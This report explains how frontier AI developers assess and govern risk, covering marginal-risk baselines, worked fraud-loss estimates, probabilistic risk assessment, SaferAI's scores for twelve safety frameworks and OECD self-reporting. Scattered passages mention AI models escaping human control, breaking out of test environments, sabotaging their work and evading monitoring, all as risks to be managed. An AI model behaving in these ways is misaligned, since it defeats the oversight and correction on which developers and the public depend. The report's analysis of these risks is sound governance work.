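Setting the risk tolerance is a different kind of problem, because expertise in hacking doesn't qualify anyone to decide how many injured patients are acceptable. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set it through a democratic process, as in aviation. Until that happens, they think developers should consult the public and explain any large departure from what other industries accept. The Oxford comparison similarly recommends that future standards tie thresholds to severity and likelihood, but Campos worked on both, so this is not independent support.

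### Should competitors' models count?

A developer that can't measure the total risk can still ask how much risk its model adds, which is called marginal risk. For a danger that existed before AI, some comparison of this kind is necessary to avoid attributing to the model attacks that would have happened anyway. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk in such cases, but expressing it as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

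The dispute over marginal risk is about which baseline to use. A developer can compare its model with the tools people had in a fixed year, with its own previous model, or with what its competitors offer today. OpenAI asks whether a model helps novices make biological weapons compared with the tools available in 2021, but it looks at competitors' models when deciding whether it may relax its safeguards. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, developers don't consistently specify which kind of baseline they mean. A claim that a model adds "little marginal risk" is hard to interpret if the baseline isn't specified.

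*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors. The idea had spread quickly. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and the first frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no such provision.

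The argument for it resembles the one for Meta's "uniquely enable" test. If criminals can already attack hospitals with a careless competitor's model, strict filters on OpenAI's equally capable model might block security researchers without protecting any patients. The filters would also cost OpenAI money that the competitor isn't spending.

But this works only under conditions that often aren't met. Williams and colleagues point out that the criminals have to know about the competitor's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The developer also has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Companies find capability and safeguards hard to measure even in their own models, and they have an obvious interest in concluding that both claims are true.

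For accidents the argument fails almost completely, because the harm grows with the number of users. If a competitor's model has 10 million users and gives dangerous advice to one in a million, it endangers ten people. A developer with 100 million users that lowers its standards to match endangers another 100. Similarly, if two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%, and Williams and colleagues worry that escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

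Marginal risk also looks like a worse guide because the more dangerous the other developers are, the smaller the share of the total risk each one can honestly report. In the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post that rejects the whole concept, one participant argues that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another commenter correctly objects that it can be much smaller, using an example of three developers whose risks are independent and 80% each. If that means an 80% chance of catastrophe from each, the total risk is 99.2%. Without one of them it would be 96%, so each developer adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total.

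Another drawback of a moving baseline is what the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, calls "risk creep". If each new model is allowed to add half a percentage point of risk to what is already available, ten releases can add five points without any of them breaking the rule. A baseline fixed in a given year avoids this because every release is measured from the same starting point. The Forum objects that a fixed baseline could handicap careful developers while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a real disadvantage for those developers, but risk creep exposes everyone else to the added risk.

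Other industries make a different kind of comparison. A principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so each improvement raises the standard for the next system. Comparing safeguards with those of a careless competitor lowers the standard. Williams and colleagues doubt that an aviation company could persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

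If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards in response to a competitor, it promises to keep them more protective than the competitor's and to share information that supports this claim. This would stop two companies with the same rule from repeatedly undercutting each other, since each would have to stay above the other. The promise protects much less against a competitor with no such rule. For example, if that competitor's safeguards stop 40% of harmful requests, OpenAI's could drop from stopping 95% to 45% without breaking the promise. The only other limit is OpenAI's separate condition that the change must not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful.

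## From test results to safeguards and release decisions

Once a developer has chosen which risks to assess and what limits to set, it has to estimate how dangerous a model is, decide how to respond and settle who makes that decision. ISO's standards and the frontier safety frameworks both cover these steps, but the frameworks base the estimate on much narrower evidence.

### What a test score leaves out

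Under ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, a risk analysis should combine several techniques, check how well existing controls work, and estimate the likelihood and severity of harm. A 2025 comparison by Ziosi and colleagues found that the companies' frameworks rely mainly on model evaluations. Several also mention threat modelling (working out who might use a model to cause harm, and how), but the companies rarely publish the results. When they use more than one technique, they often don't explain how they combine the findings.

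Suppose a model scores 70% on a test of writing fraudulent emails. The score doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed or how much their victims would lose. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues warn in their 2026 list of open problems that evaluations alone cannot measure risk.

The score can also understate the model's ability. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its users will have, and a more skilled user might succeed where the testers failed. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluations can only establish a lower bound on what a model can do.

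Some frameworks address part of this problem in ways the AI risk standards do not. Google DeepMind gives models extra tools and supporting software during tests, so that the results reflect what other people are likely to build with the models. Meta considers how it plans to release a model, which matters most if it intends to publish the weights.

### From a score to an amount of harm

An invented example shows how much the missing information matters. Criminals try to trick companies into paying fake invoices 1,000 times a year. The model's help would raise their success rate from 1% to 1.5%. Each success costs the victim $2 million.

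- Without the model, 10 frauds succeed.
- With the model, 15 succeed.
- The 5 added frauds cost $10 million a year.
- If safeguards prevent 80% of the added frauds, 1 remains, at a cost of $2 million.

The $2 million is the residual risk that the model adds, expressed as an expected loss. It depends on five inputs. The table shows how the figure changes when one input varies and the others stay at their best estimates.

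| Input | Best estimate | Alternative | Added loss after safeguards, using the alternative | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year once the model is available | 1,000 | 3,000 | $14 million | Banks, police, monitoring of users |
| Success rate without the model | 1% | 0.5% | $4 million | Records of past fraud |
| Success rate with the model | 1.5% | 2% | $4 million | Model evaluations, trials with people |
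| Loss per success | $2 million | $4 million | $4 million | Insurance claims, company accounts |
| Share of added frauds that safeguards prevent | 80% | 50% | $5 million | Tests of the safeguards |

The number of attempts matters most here. If the model makes fraud so cheap that criminals attempt it 3,000 times a year, 45 frauds succeed instead of 10. The added loss before safeguards is $70 million, although the model's test score hasn't changed. If all five alternatives are true, the loss after safeguards is $110 million, or 55 times the best estimate.

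Tests of the model and its safeguards can inform only two of the five inputs, and even those are hard to measure. An uplift study measures the model's effect directly by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. The developer would need about 7,700 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% at the usual 5% significance level. It would probably study an easier step instead, such as whether employees reply to the first email, and then estimate the effect on completed frauds. According to Ziosi and colleagues, evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon beyond basic red-teaming.

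The developer could also misread a test of its safeguards, because safeguards that block 80% of requests may prevent fewer than 80% of frauds if criminals try again. If each request has an independent 20% chance of getting through, a criminal who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting help at least once.

The calculation is still useful because it shows what the developer most needs to find out. In this case, the developer would probably learn more by asking banks how criminals choose their targets than by running another test of the model's emails.

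### Early-warning tests

Many frameworks, unlike general risk standards, call for a low-effort test first and a deeper one if the result warrants it. Microsoft looks for early signs of high-risk abilities and assesses a model in more depth if it finds them. At the time of the Oxford comparison, Anthropic made an initial assessment and followed it with a more comprehensive one where appropriate. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC Guide 51 describes risk analysis in detail but doesn't mention this practice.

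Using quick tests to decide which model versions need a full study can save a lot of money. Suppose a developer produces 20 versions of a model in a year, a quick test costs $10,000 and a full study costs $500,000. Studying every version fully would cost $10 million. If the developer runs the quick test on all 20 and only three need a full study, the total is $1.7 million.

A dangerous model that passes the quick test never gets the full study, so a developer should set the trigger low enough to produce some false alarms. It should also be careful about skipping tests because a model resembles an earlier one. A new model might have the same test scores as the last one but come with access to users' email accounts, which would greatly affect the risk of fraud. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, lets a manufacturer reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining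 how the differences could affect the hazards. Meta and Anthropic have also used comparisons with other models to decide which tests to run, but Ziosi and colleagues could not tell whether the companies examined the differences in this way.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate how likely meltdowns are without waiting for them to happen. They trace the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, then estimate how likely each sequence is and how bad the result would be. Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, adapted the method to general-purpose AI and put it into a spreadsheet that guides assessors through it.

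1. **Choose an aspect of the system.** The assessors go through a list covering the model's abilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect.
2. **Write scenarios.** For each aspect, they ask what harm would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. They trace the steps forward from the model to the harm, or backward from the harm to the model.
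3. **Estimate severity.** They place the harm on one of six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, using reference points such as deaths and economic damage.
4. **Estimate likelihood.** They choose one of nine levels. The highest covers odds between 1 in 1 and 1 in 10, and the lowest covers odds beyond one in a trillion.
5. **Record the reasoning.** They write down their evidence, assumptions and doubts, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong.

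The spreadsheet converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. Its main output is a report card with the highest risk level for each group of aspects. A second table counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a log records the reasoning behind them.

In step 2, assessors consider harm from a model being very good at something, such as breaking into hospitals, and from it being bad at something, such as calculating drug doses. Capability thresholds mostly cover the first kind of harm. Wisakanto and colleagues also want assessors to look for combinations, such as a model that is excellent at planning but poor at noticing side effects.

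#### Does it give false precision?

For step 4, the assessors can multiply the probabilities along a scenario, as in an event tree. The following numbers for the hospital example are invented. There is a 30% chance that the model has the necessary ability. If it does, there is a 10% chance that somebody uses it for an attack within a year, and an attack has a 15% chance of injuring patients. The probability of the whole scenario is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.0045, or about 1 in 220.

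A common objection is that this figure looks like a measurement but comes from three guesses. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create false precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or divide a budget.

Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands instead of exact probabilities. If a band runs from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, for example, an estimate of 1 in 220 could be wrong by a factor of two and still fall in the right band. But errors multiply along with the probabilities, so several large errors in the same direction can put the estimate in the wrong band. If each of the three guesses is three times too low, the true probability is 27 times higher, or about 1 in 8, which belongs in the top band.

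The rules for combining estimates also affect the result. When assessors still disagree after discussing their reasons, the method keeps the highest well-justified estimate, and the report card shows the highest level in each group. This is a sensible precaution against underestimating risk, but a team that writes 200 scenarios will tend to report a higher maximum than one that writes 20, even for the same model. A company could therefore get a better report card by writing fewer scenarios. The spreadsheet records which version of the procedure the assessors used and whether they worked as a team, so readers can avoid some unfair comparisons.

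The written reasoning is probably more valuable than the score, because it lets critics dispute individual estimates. If the chance of misuse should be 40% instead of 10%, for instance, the result rises to about 1 in 56. The method still needs more testing. Experts from other high-risk industries reviewed it during development, but the spreadsheet was an early version still in its first user tests when the paper came out.

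### Judging the risk before and after safeguards

Guide 51 describes risk evaluation as a repeated step. The developer evaluates the risk, adds safeguards, and then evaluates the remaining risk. Ziosi and colleagues found that few frameworks clearly separate the two evaluations. Microsoft's framework does, and it bases release decisions on both results.

The first evaluation is useful even if the release decision depends on the second. In the fraud example, the added risk is $10 million a year before safeguards and $2 million after them. The difference shows how much the developer depends on its safeguards. If they stop working for one month of the year, the added risk for that year rises to about $2.7 million. If the developer publishes the weights and users remove the safeguards, the added risk returns to $10 million a year.

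Suppose the developer's limit is $5 million. It then has several options:

- **Proceed** if it is confident in the $2 million estimate.
- **Analyse further** if it doesn't know whether criminals will make 1,000 attempts or 3,000, because the residual risk could then be anywhere from $2 million to $14 million.
- **Strengthen the safeguards** if the risk is above the limit and better filters could reduce it enough.
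- **Withhold the model** if they couldn't.
- **Stop development** if the model could cause serious harm before release. This would be excessive for invoice fraud by customers, but not for a model that might break out of its test environment.

ISO 31000 allows a wide range of responses, including further analysis and keeping existing controls. The frameworks tie results to decisions more directly, as Meta did with its rules on when to stop developing a model or withhold it. This makes it harder for a company to find a serious risk and not act on it.

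Further analysis is an important option when tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. This was better than relying on an uncertain conclusion alone, although Anthropic still made the judgement itself.

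Stopping is rarer, but OpenAI did pause training after the Hugging Face incident. That incident was an accident, and accidents can happen between scheduled evaluations, so a developer also needs a way to stop work at those times.

### Choosing the safeguards

Guide 51 gives first priority to making the product itself safe, then to guards and protective devices, and then to information for users. This is because built-in safety tends to last, while guards can fail and people can ignore warnings.

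This order is hard to follow for a general-purpose model. A developer might leave some dangerous biological data out of the training set, but it can't remove the ability to write a convincing fake invoice without also removing the ability to write a real one. It has to rely more on guards, such as filters and account bans. The frameworks are more useful than ISO/IEC 23894 here because they describe AI-specific safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering misuse, and releasing a model in stages so that others can prepare. Banks, for instance, could use early access to improve their checks on invoices.

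The standards are stronger on planning. They call for an organisation to justify its choice of treatment, explain how it will carry it out and check whether it worked. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks list possible safeguards but rarely explain how the companies will implement them. OpenAI was an exception, with a process for selecting safeguards and deciding whether they are sufficient. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes separate Safeguards Reports on how the company designs its safeguards and verifies that they work.

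### Weighing the remaining risk against the benefits

Several companies consider residual risk before releasing a model. Meta assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, and Microsoft also asks whether the model's added benefits outweigh that risk. OpenAI considers how likely severe harm is with its safeguards in place. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic weighs residual risk against benefits to the world in its Risk Reports.

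Comparing risks with benefits can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the model in the fraud example brings benefits worth $50 million a year. These outweigh both the residual risk of $2 million and the $10 million risk without safeguards. A developer that applied only this test could remove its filters to save money and still pass.

The developer should also apply the ALARP principle, which means keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable". If the filters cost $1 million a year and prevent $8 million in losses, the developer should keep them however large the model's benefits are. The people who benefit may not be the ones who bear the risk. Customers get most of the $50 million in benefits, while the companies that pay the fake invoices may not use the model at all.

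#### Adding up several risks

Under the frameworks, each kind of risk is mostly judged separately, which can hide a large total risk, as with the company's two hiring tools. Ziosi and colleagues report in their 2026 list that developers' rules for judging total risk are often missing or unstated.

One approach from other industries, called "globally at least equivalent", allows an increase in one risk if there is an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. A developer might argue that its model helps banks detect more fraud than it helps criminals commit. This is reasonable if the same companies gain and lose and the developer can measure both effects. It makes much less sense to offset a risk of biological attack with a reduction in invoice fraud, and there is no agreed way to measure privacy violations on the same scale as either.

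#### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, not only before release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

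A written argument lets reviewers see which claims a decision depends on. But if the argument depends on eight independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all eight are true is only 66%. The argument also can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues worry that safety cases could create a false sense of safety where risks are numerous and hard to model. Safety cases are therefore most useful when they include the strongest arguments against their conclusions.

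Developers usually have to explain a public release, but much less is known about how they decide to use a new model internally. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly, it promises to publish an analysis within 30 days. Its next Risk Report must also review whether decisions to use such models internally still look reasonable. Outsiders can therefore learn about the risk, but possibly only after employees have used the model for several weeks.

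### Who decides?

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 make top management accountable for managing risk and a separate oversight body accountable for checking how well management does it. The roles are separate because the executives who want to release a model in time for a product launch shouldn't be the only people who judge whether it is safe.

The frameworks name specific people and groups, which makes it easier to know whom to hold responsible. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, reviews reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, assesses the residual risk, and advises the company's leadership on release. A board committee provides oversight. Google has an AGI Safety Council, and Microsoft assigns responsibility to executive officers. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that some of the variation reflects the companies' structures, since AI is the main product of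 OpenAI and Anthropic but one of many at Google, Microsoft and Meta. The standards and frameworks give little guidance on adapting the roles to each structure.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has a lot of power. Under the company's policy, the officer proposes changes to the rules, interprets them, approves decisions under them and receives reports of violations. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of a decision only afterwards. To limit the officer's power, employees can report to someone else, at least one board member must be able to receive complaints about the officer, and the board gets a quarterly update on reported violations. But these protections mostly help once an employee thinks something has gone wrong, and they don't give an independent body a say before an ordinary release.

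Oversight works best if it comes before the decision. Suppose the managers in the fraud example estimate 1,000 attempts a year and want to proceed. A board committee that sees the analysis beforehand can ask what happens if there are 3,000, and delay the release until someone has an answer. If the committee first sees the analysis a week after release, criminals may already be using the model by the time it asks.

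Oversight also takes money and staff. The standards call for both, but most frameworks are vague about them or leave them out. A safety officer's authority to stop a release is of little use if the team has only two days to test the model.

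## How much of the risk process developers' frameworks cover

Ziosi and colleagues compared five companies' frameworks with the standards but did not score them. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has scored twelve frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports scores from 8% for Cohere's framework to 34% for Anthropic's, with a median of 18%.

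### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The twelve companies had each published the framework they promised in Seoul. Six other signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not.

SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on each of 65 criteria, which it derived from the proposal by Campos and colleagues. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight. Risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment match steps in ISO 31000. The fourth, governance, covers much of the same material as that standard's advice on leadership and roles.

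Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0%, if the framework doesn't mention the subject, to 100%, if its treatment is exemplary. For example, one criterion is whether a company describes, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta scored 75% because it listed the outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from scams. xAI scored 50% because it gave a figure for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it.

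Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may". Two researchers scored the frameworks, and two others checked the scores for consistency. SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so a company that thinks it deserved 50% instead of 25% can look up the passage and dispute the score.

SaferAI's benchmark is much more demanding than ISO/IEC 23894. SaferAI asks companies to state their limit as a severity and a probability, while the ISO standard lets them express it in any form. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean that a company follows 18% of the ISO standard.

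### The results

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% | 18% |
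| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 28% | 54% | 75% | 51% |

The "peer ceiling" is the score a hypothetical company would get if it adopted the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks for each criterion. It is 51%, almost three times the median.

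Some practices worth copying come from companies other than the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These other companies got the top score on 24 of the 65 criteria. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has a management committee for AI risk and promises yearly outside audits. NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves final decisions to its board or the board's risk committee. Stelling and colleagues point out that such promises may be easier to publish for a company under less pressure to carry them out.

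Governance has the widest gap between the median and the ceiling, at 55 percentage points. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, board committees and internal auditors. AI companies can copy these arrangements without waiting for new research, but most have not. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, and Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because the necessary methods may not exist yet.

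#### A ceiling that looks too low

The 28% ceiling for risk analysis is probably a mistake. It equals OpenAI's score, which could happen only if no other company did noticeably better on any criterion in that group, but several did. For example, G42 scored 90% and OpenAI 10% on describing how well a model must be protected from theft at each level of ability. The true ceiling for risk analysis must therefore be above 28%, and the overall ceiling above 51%.

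The individual scores still support part of the explanation. No company states its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. None scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as stopping 99% of harmful requests. But by copying one another, companies could improve their risk analysis more than the published ceiling suggests.

### What most frameworks leave out

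No company scored above 10% on having a process for finding kinds of risk that aren't already on its list, and eight scored zero. In this area the frameworks fall short even of ISO/IEC 23894, which recommends considering previously unidentified risks. Meta is a partial exception, since it describes workshops and threat modelling that could add new areas of risk after a model's release. OpenAI did better in its 2023 framework, which set up a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories and acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete.

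All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will accept. Even those that give numbers set different thresholds. An attack on a power grid that killed 500 people would pass xAI's threshold of 100 deaths, but it would not pass OpenAI's threshold of thousands unless it also caused enormous damage or many grave injuries. Neither company states how likely such an event would have to be for the company to stop. Almost none of the companies described asking outsiders for guidance on their limits, and none scored above 10% for it.

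Loss of control was the weakest part of risk treatment. SaferAI looked for "assurance processes", meaning ways to show that a model with dangerous abilities won't cause harm. The median score was 6% and the best, OpenAI's, was 30%. Companies mostly described research they were doing or planned to do. Google DeepMind called its thresholds for misaligned models exploratory and didn't tie them to a limit on acceptable risk.

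A company can't fairly be blamed for lacking a safeguard that nobody has invented, but it can commit to stopping if its model reaches a dangerous level without one. On that criterion, the four best companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) scored only 50%, because their commitments had gaps or qualifications. For instance, xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

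Lack of scientific knowledge is a poor excuse for the gaps in oversight:

- Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft did best, with 50%, for stating that its framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit.
- Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive for AI risk, its Responsible Scaling Officer. The median score was zero.
- All twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators write their findings independently and without suppression.

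An internal auditor could, for example, check whether a developer ran its tests on time and whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the results. Neither check requires a new way to measure catastrophic risk.

### Promises that became weaker

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks in 2025 while SaferAI was scoring them. Stelling and colleagues compared the old and new texts and lowered some scores.

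| Company | Subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside testing | Committed to having outside red-teams test its safeguards | Says it may give vetted red-teams unredacted copies of its publications |
| xAI | Emergencies | Committed to notifying law enforcement immediately | Says it "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | Threshold for AI research | Gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example | Refers only to acceleration from "historical rates" |
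| Google DeepMind | Safety cases | Said that it would update them through red-teaming and new threat models | Says that it may update them if monitoring shows a need |
| Google DeepMind | Oversight | Named three internal councils | Refers to an "appropriate governance function" |

Google DeepMind's research threshold originally referred to a doubling of progress, so an outsider could at least ask whether progress had doubled. The later text refers only to a substantial increase, so the company could decide that a 50% increase qualifies or that a threefold increase doesn't.

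The same revision added harmful manipulation, and Google DeepMind became the only company in the study to cover all four areas SaferAI looked for. The new text covers more risks, but often in vaguer terms.

Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind explained these changes, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies had good reasons, such as fixing a badly designed promise, or were retreating from their commitments. Anthropic handled this better in February 2026. When it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, it published its reasons at length, so critics could at least argue with them.

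### How much the scores can show

SaferAI scored the companies' written frameworks, not their behaviour. xAI scored 75% for its promises to disclose risks publicly, even though it had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. A company with careful staff but a short framework could score too low. Stelling and colleagues accept this possibility because they think companies should make their risk management practices public.

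The criteria also mostly reward having a process, regardless of how well it is designed. Meta did well on describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) likewise credits Meta with the only thresholds based on outcomes, but adds that the trigger for safeguards is too high. Meta can do well on these criteria even if that is true, because they mostly don't assess where the trigger is set.

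The benchmark comes from SaferAI itself, since Campos and Papadatos worked on both the proposal and the scoring. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. It disclosed this, and readers can check its published reasoning for favouritism. Even if the scoring is fair, a company that gets help from the people who wrote the criteria is likely to score well.

The ranking also depends on the weights. If governance were left out, OpenAI would average 33% and Anthropic 29%, so they would swap places, and G42 would fall from third to fifth. Small differences also deserve little attention because some figures in the paper's discussion don't match its tables. For example, G42's governance score is 38% in one place and 42% in another.

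A different benchmark can also produce much higher scores. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies against 42 policies in British government guidance from 2023 and found that none met more than 82% of them. The lower scores in SaferAI's study don't show that companies' safety work got worse, because the two studies used different criteria. SaferAI deliberately chose a standard that no AI company could be expected to meet yet.

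*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, with 21 indicators to guide the graders. Some criteria are broad qualities such as robustness, which could help graders catch a threshold that is clearly written but far too high, though they might disagree more often than they would over a checklist.

#### Do other assessments agree?

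SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, a website that rates AI companies' safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, also rated Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, because AI Lab Watch and the institute also consider things like safety research and model cards. The broader ratings are probably more useful for judging which company does more for safety, while SaferAI's scores are better for finding out what a company has promised.

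Assessors agree more about the frameworks' weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It concludes that these frameworks still have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision-making authority. SaferAI found the same three problems in the older frameworks.

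SaferAI's scores for individual companies are out of date. They cover version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025. Version 3 would probably lose marks for its weaker commitment to pause, but it might gain some for regular Risk Reports. Meta has replaced its framework since then, and OpenAI is rewriting its own.

### What companies report about themselves

Frameworks contain promises about the future. Companies also describe their current practices in a reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which began in 2023 and produced a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The OECD runs the scheme and publishes the reports.

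*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports submitted by late November 2025. Nine came from Japanese organisations and seven from American ones. Eighteen of the organisations were large, and three had fewer than ten employees. They included Amazon, the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi and small AI firms, so the reports cover a much wider group than the frontier developers.

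The first version of the scheme had 39 questions, mostly open-ended, and the answers ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on its models. Readers could learn a lot from a single report but had trouble comparing reports. If one company describes how it tests a chatbot and another describes its ethics committee, readers can't tell which manages risk better.

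The OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, with tick-boxes alongside the written answers. More than 50 organisations pledged to take part (OECD, 2026), and they had submitted 31 reports by the end of September, according to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*. Organisations have until 15 January 2027 to submit reports for the OECD's full analysis.

*Governing agentic AI*, which the OECD published on 1 December 2026, gives early results on AI agents from the new format. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents. Twenty of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks, but only eight of the 26 described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, data, memory and connections to other software. The other 18 may do so without having mentioned it. If they don't, they could miss the risk that appears when someone connects a harmless model to a payment account.

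#### Can anyone trust a self-report?

Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The OECD checks that they are eligible and the report is complete but doesn't verify the contents, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. A report is therefore good evidence of what a company is willing to say in public but weaker evidence that the company does what it says, and it usually can't show whether the practice works.

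The reports have other uses. According to OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, several participants in the first round found that writing one clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. Companies can also learn from each other's methods, and customers can ask a supplier about what it has reported.

Participants strongly objected to any ranking of the OECD self-reports because it could penalise honesty, while SaferAI hopes that publicly scoring frameworks will push companies to improve. Each position makes sense for the type of document it concerns. A framework sets out a company's commitments, and outsiders need to know how firm they are. But if the OECD ranked the self-reports, a company that admitted its agents had twice evaded monitoring might rank below one that had never checked for evasion.

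#### Do developers use ISO/IEC 23894?

There is little public evidence that developers use ISO/IEC 23894. The OECD's ten main findings from the first 20 reports mention the OECD's own AI principles and the EU's AI Act as frameworks that companies' approaches to risk align with, but not ISO/IEC 23894. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes companies' security practices as "often aligned with ISO or NIST standards" but doesn't specify which. The ISO standards probably include ISO/IEC 27001, a general information security standard that is much older than ISO/IEC 23894.

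This doesn't prove that developers ignore ISO/IEC 23894. A summary of 20 reports can leave out a standard that several of them cite, and a company can follow the ISO process without naming it. A company could also list the standard in its report even if it has barely applied it. The OECD warns that taking part in its scheme doesn't mean a company complies with any other framework.

Certificates can't settle the matter either, because a guidance standard has no certified users to count.

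## Certification, law and outside checks

Some organizations are certified to ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for an AI management system that an auditor can check. Certification is one way the advice in ISO/IEC 23894 can become binding on a company. European and American laws provide other ways. Since autumn 2026, two frontier developers have also let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

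### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001 turns much of the familiar risk process into requirements. An organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It must assess the possible consequences for itself, individuals and societies, and estimate their likelihood where applicable. It must then compare its safeguards with a reference list in Annex A and write a "statement of applicability" that justifies including or excluding each safeguard. Designated managers must approve the treatment plan and accept the residual risk.

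The notes in the standard refer readers to ISO/IEC 23894 for advice on how to do this. Notes are not requirements, so a company can earn a certificate without reading ISO/IEC 23894.

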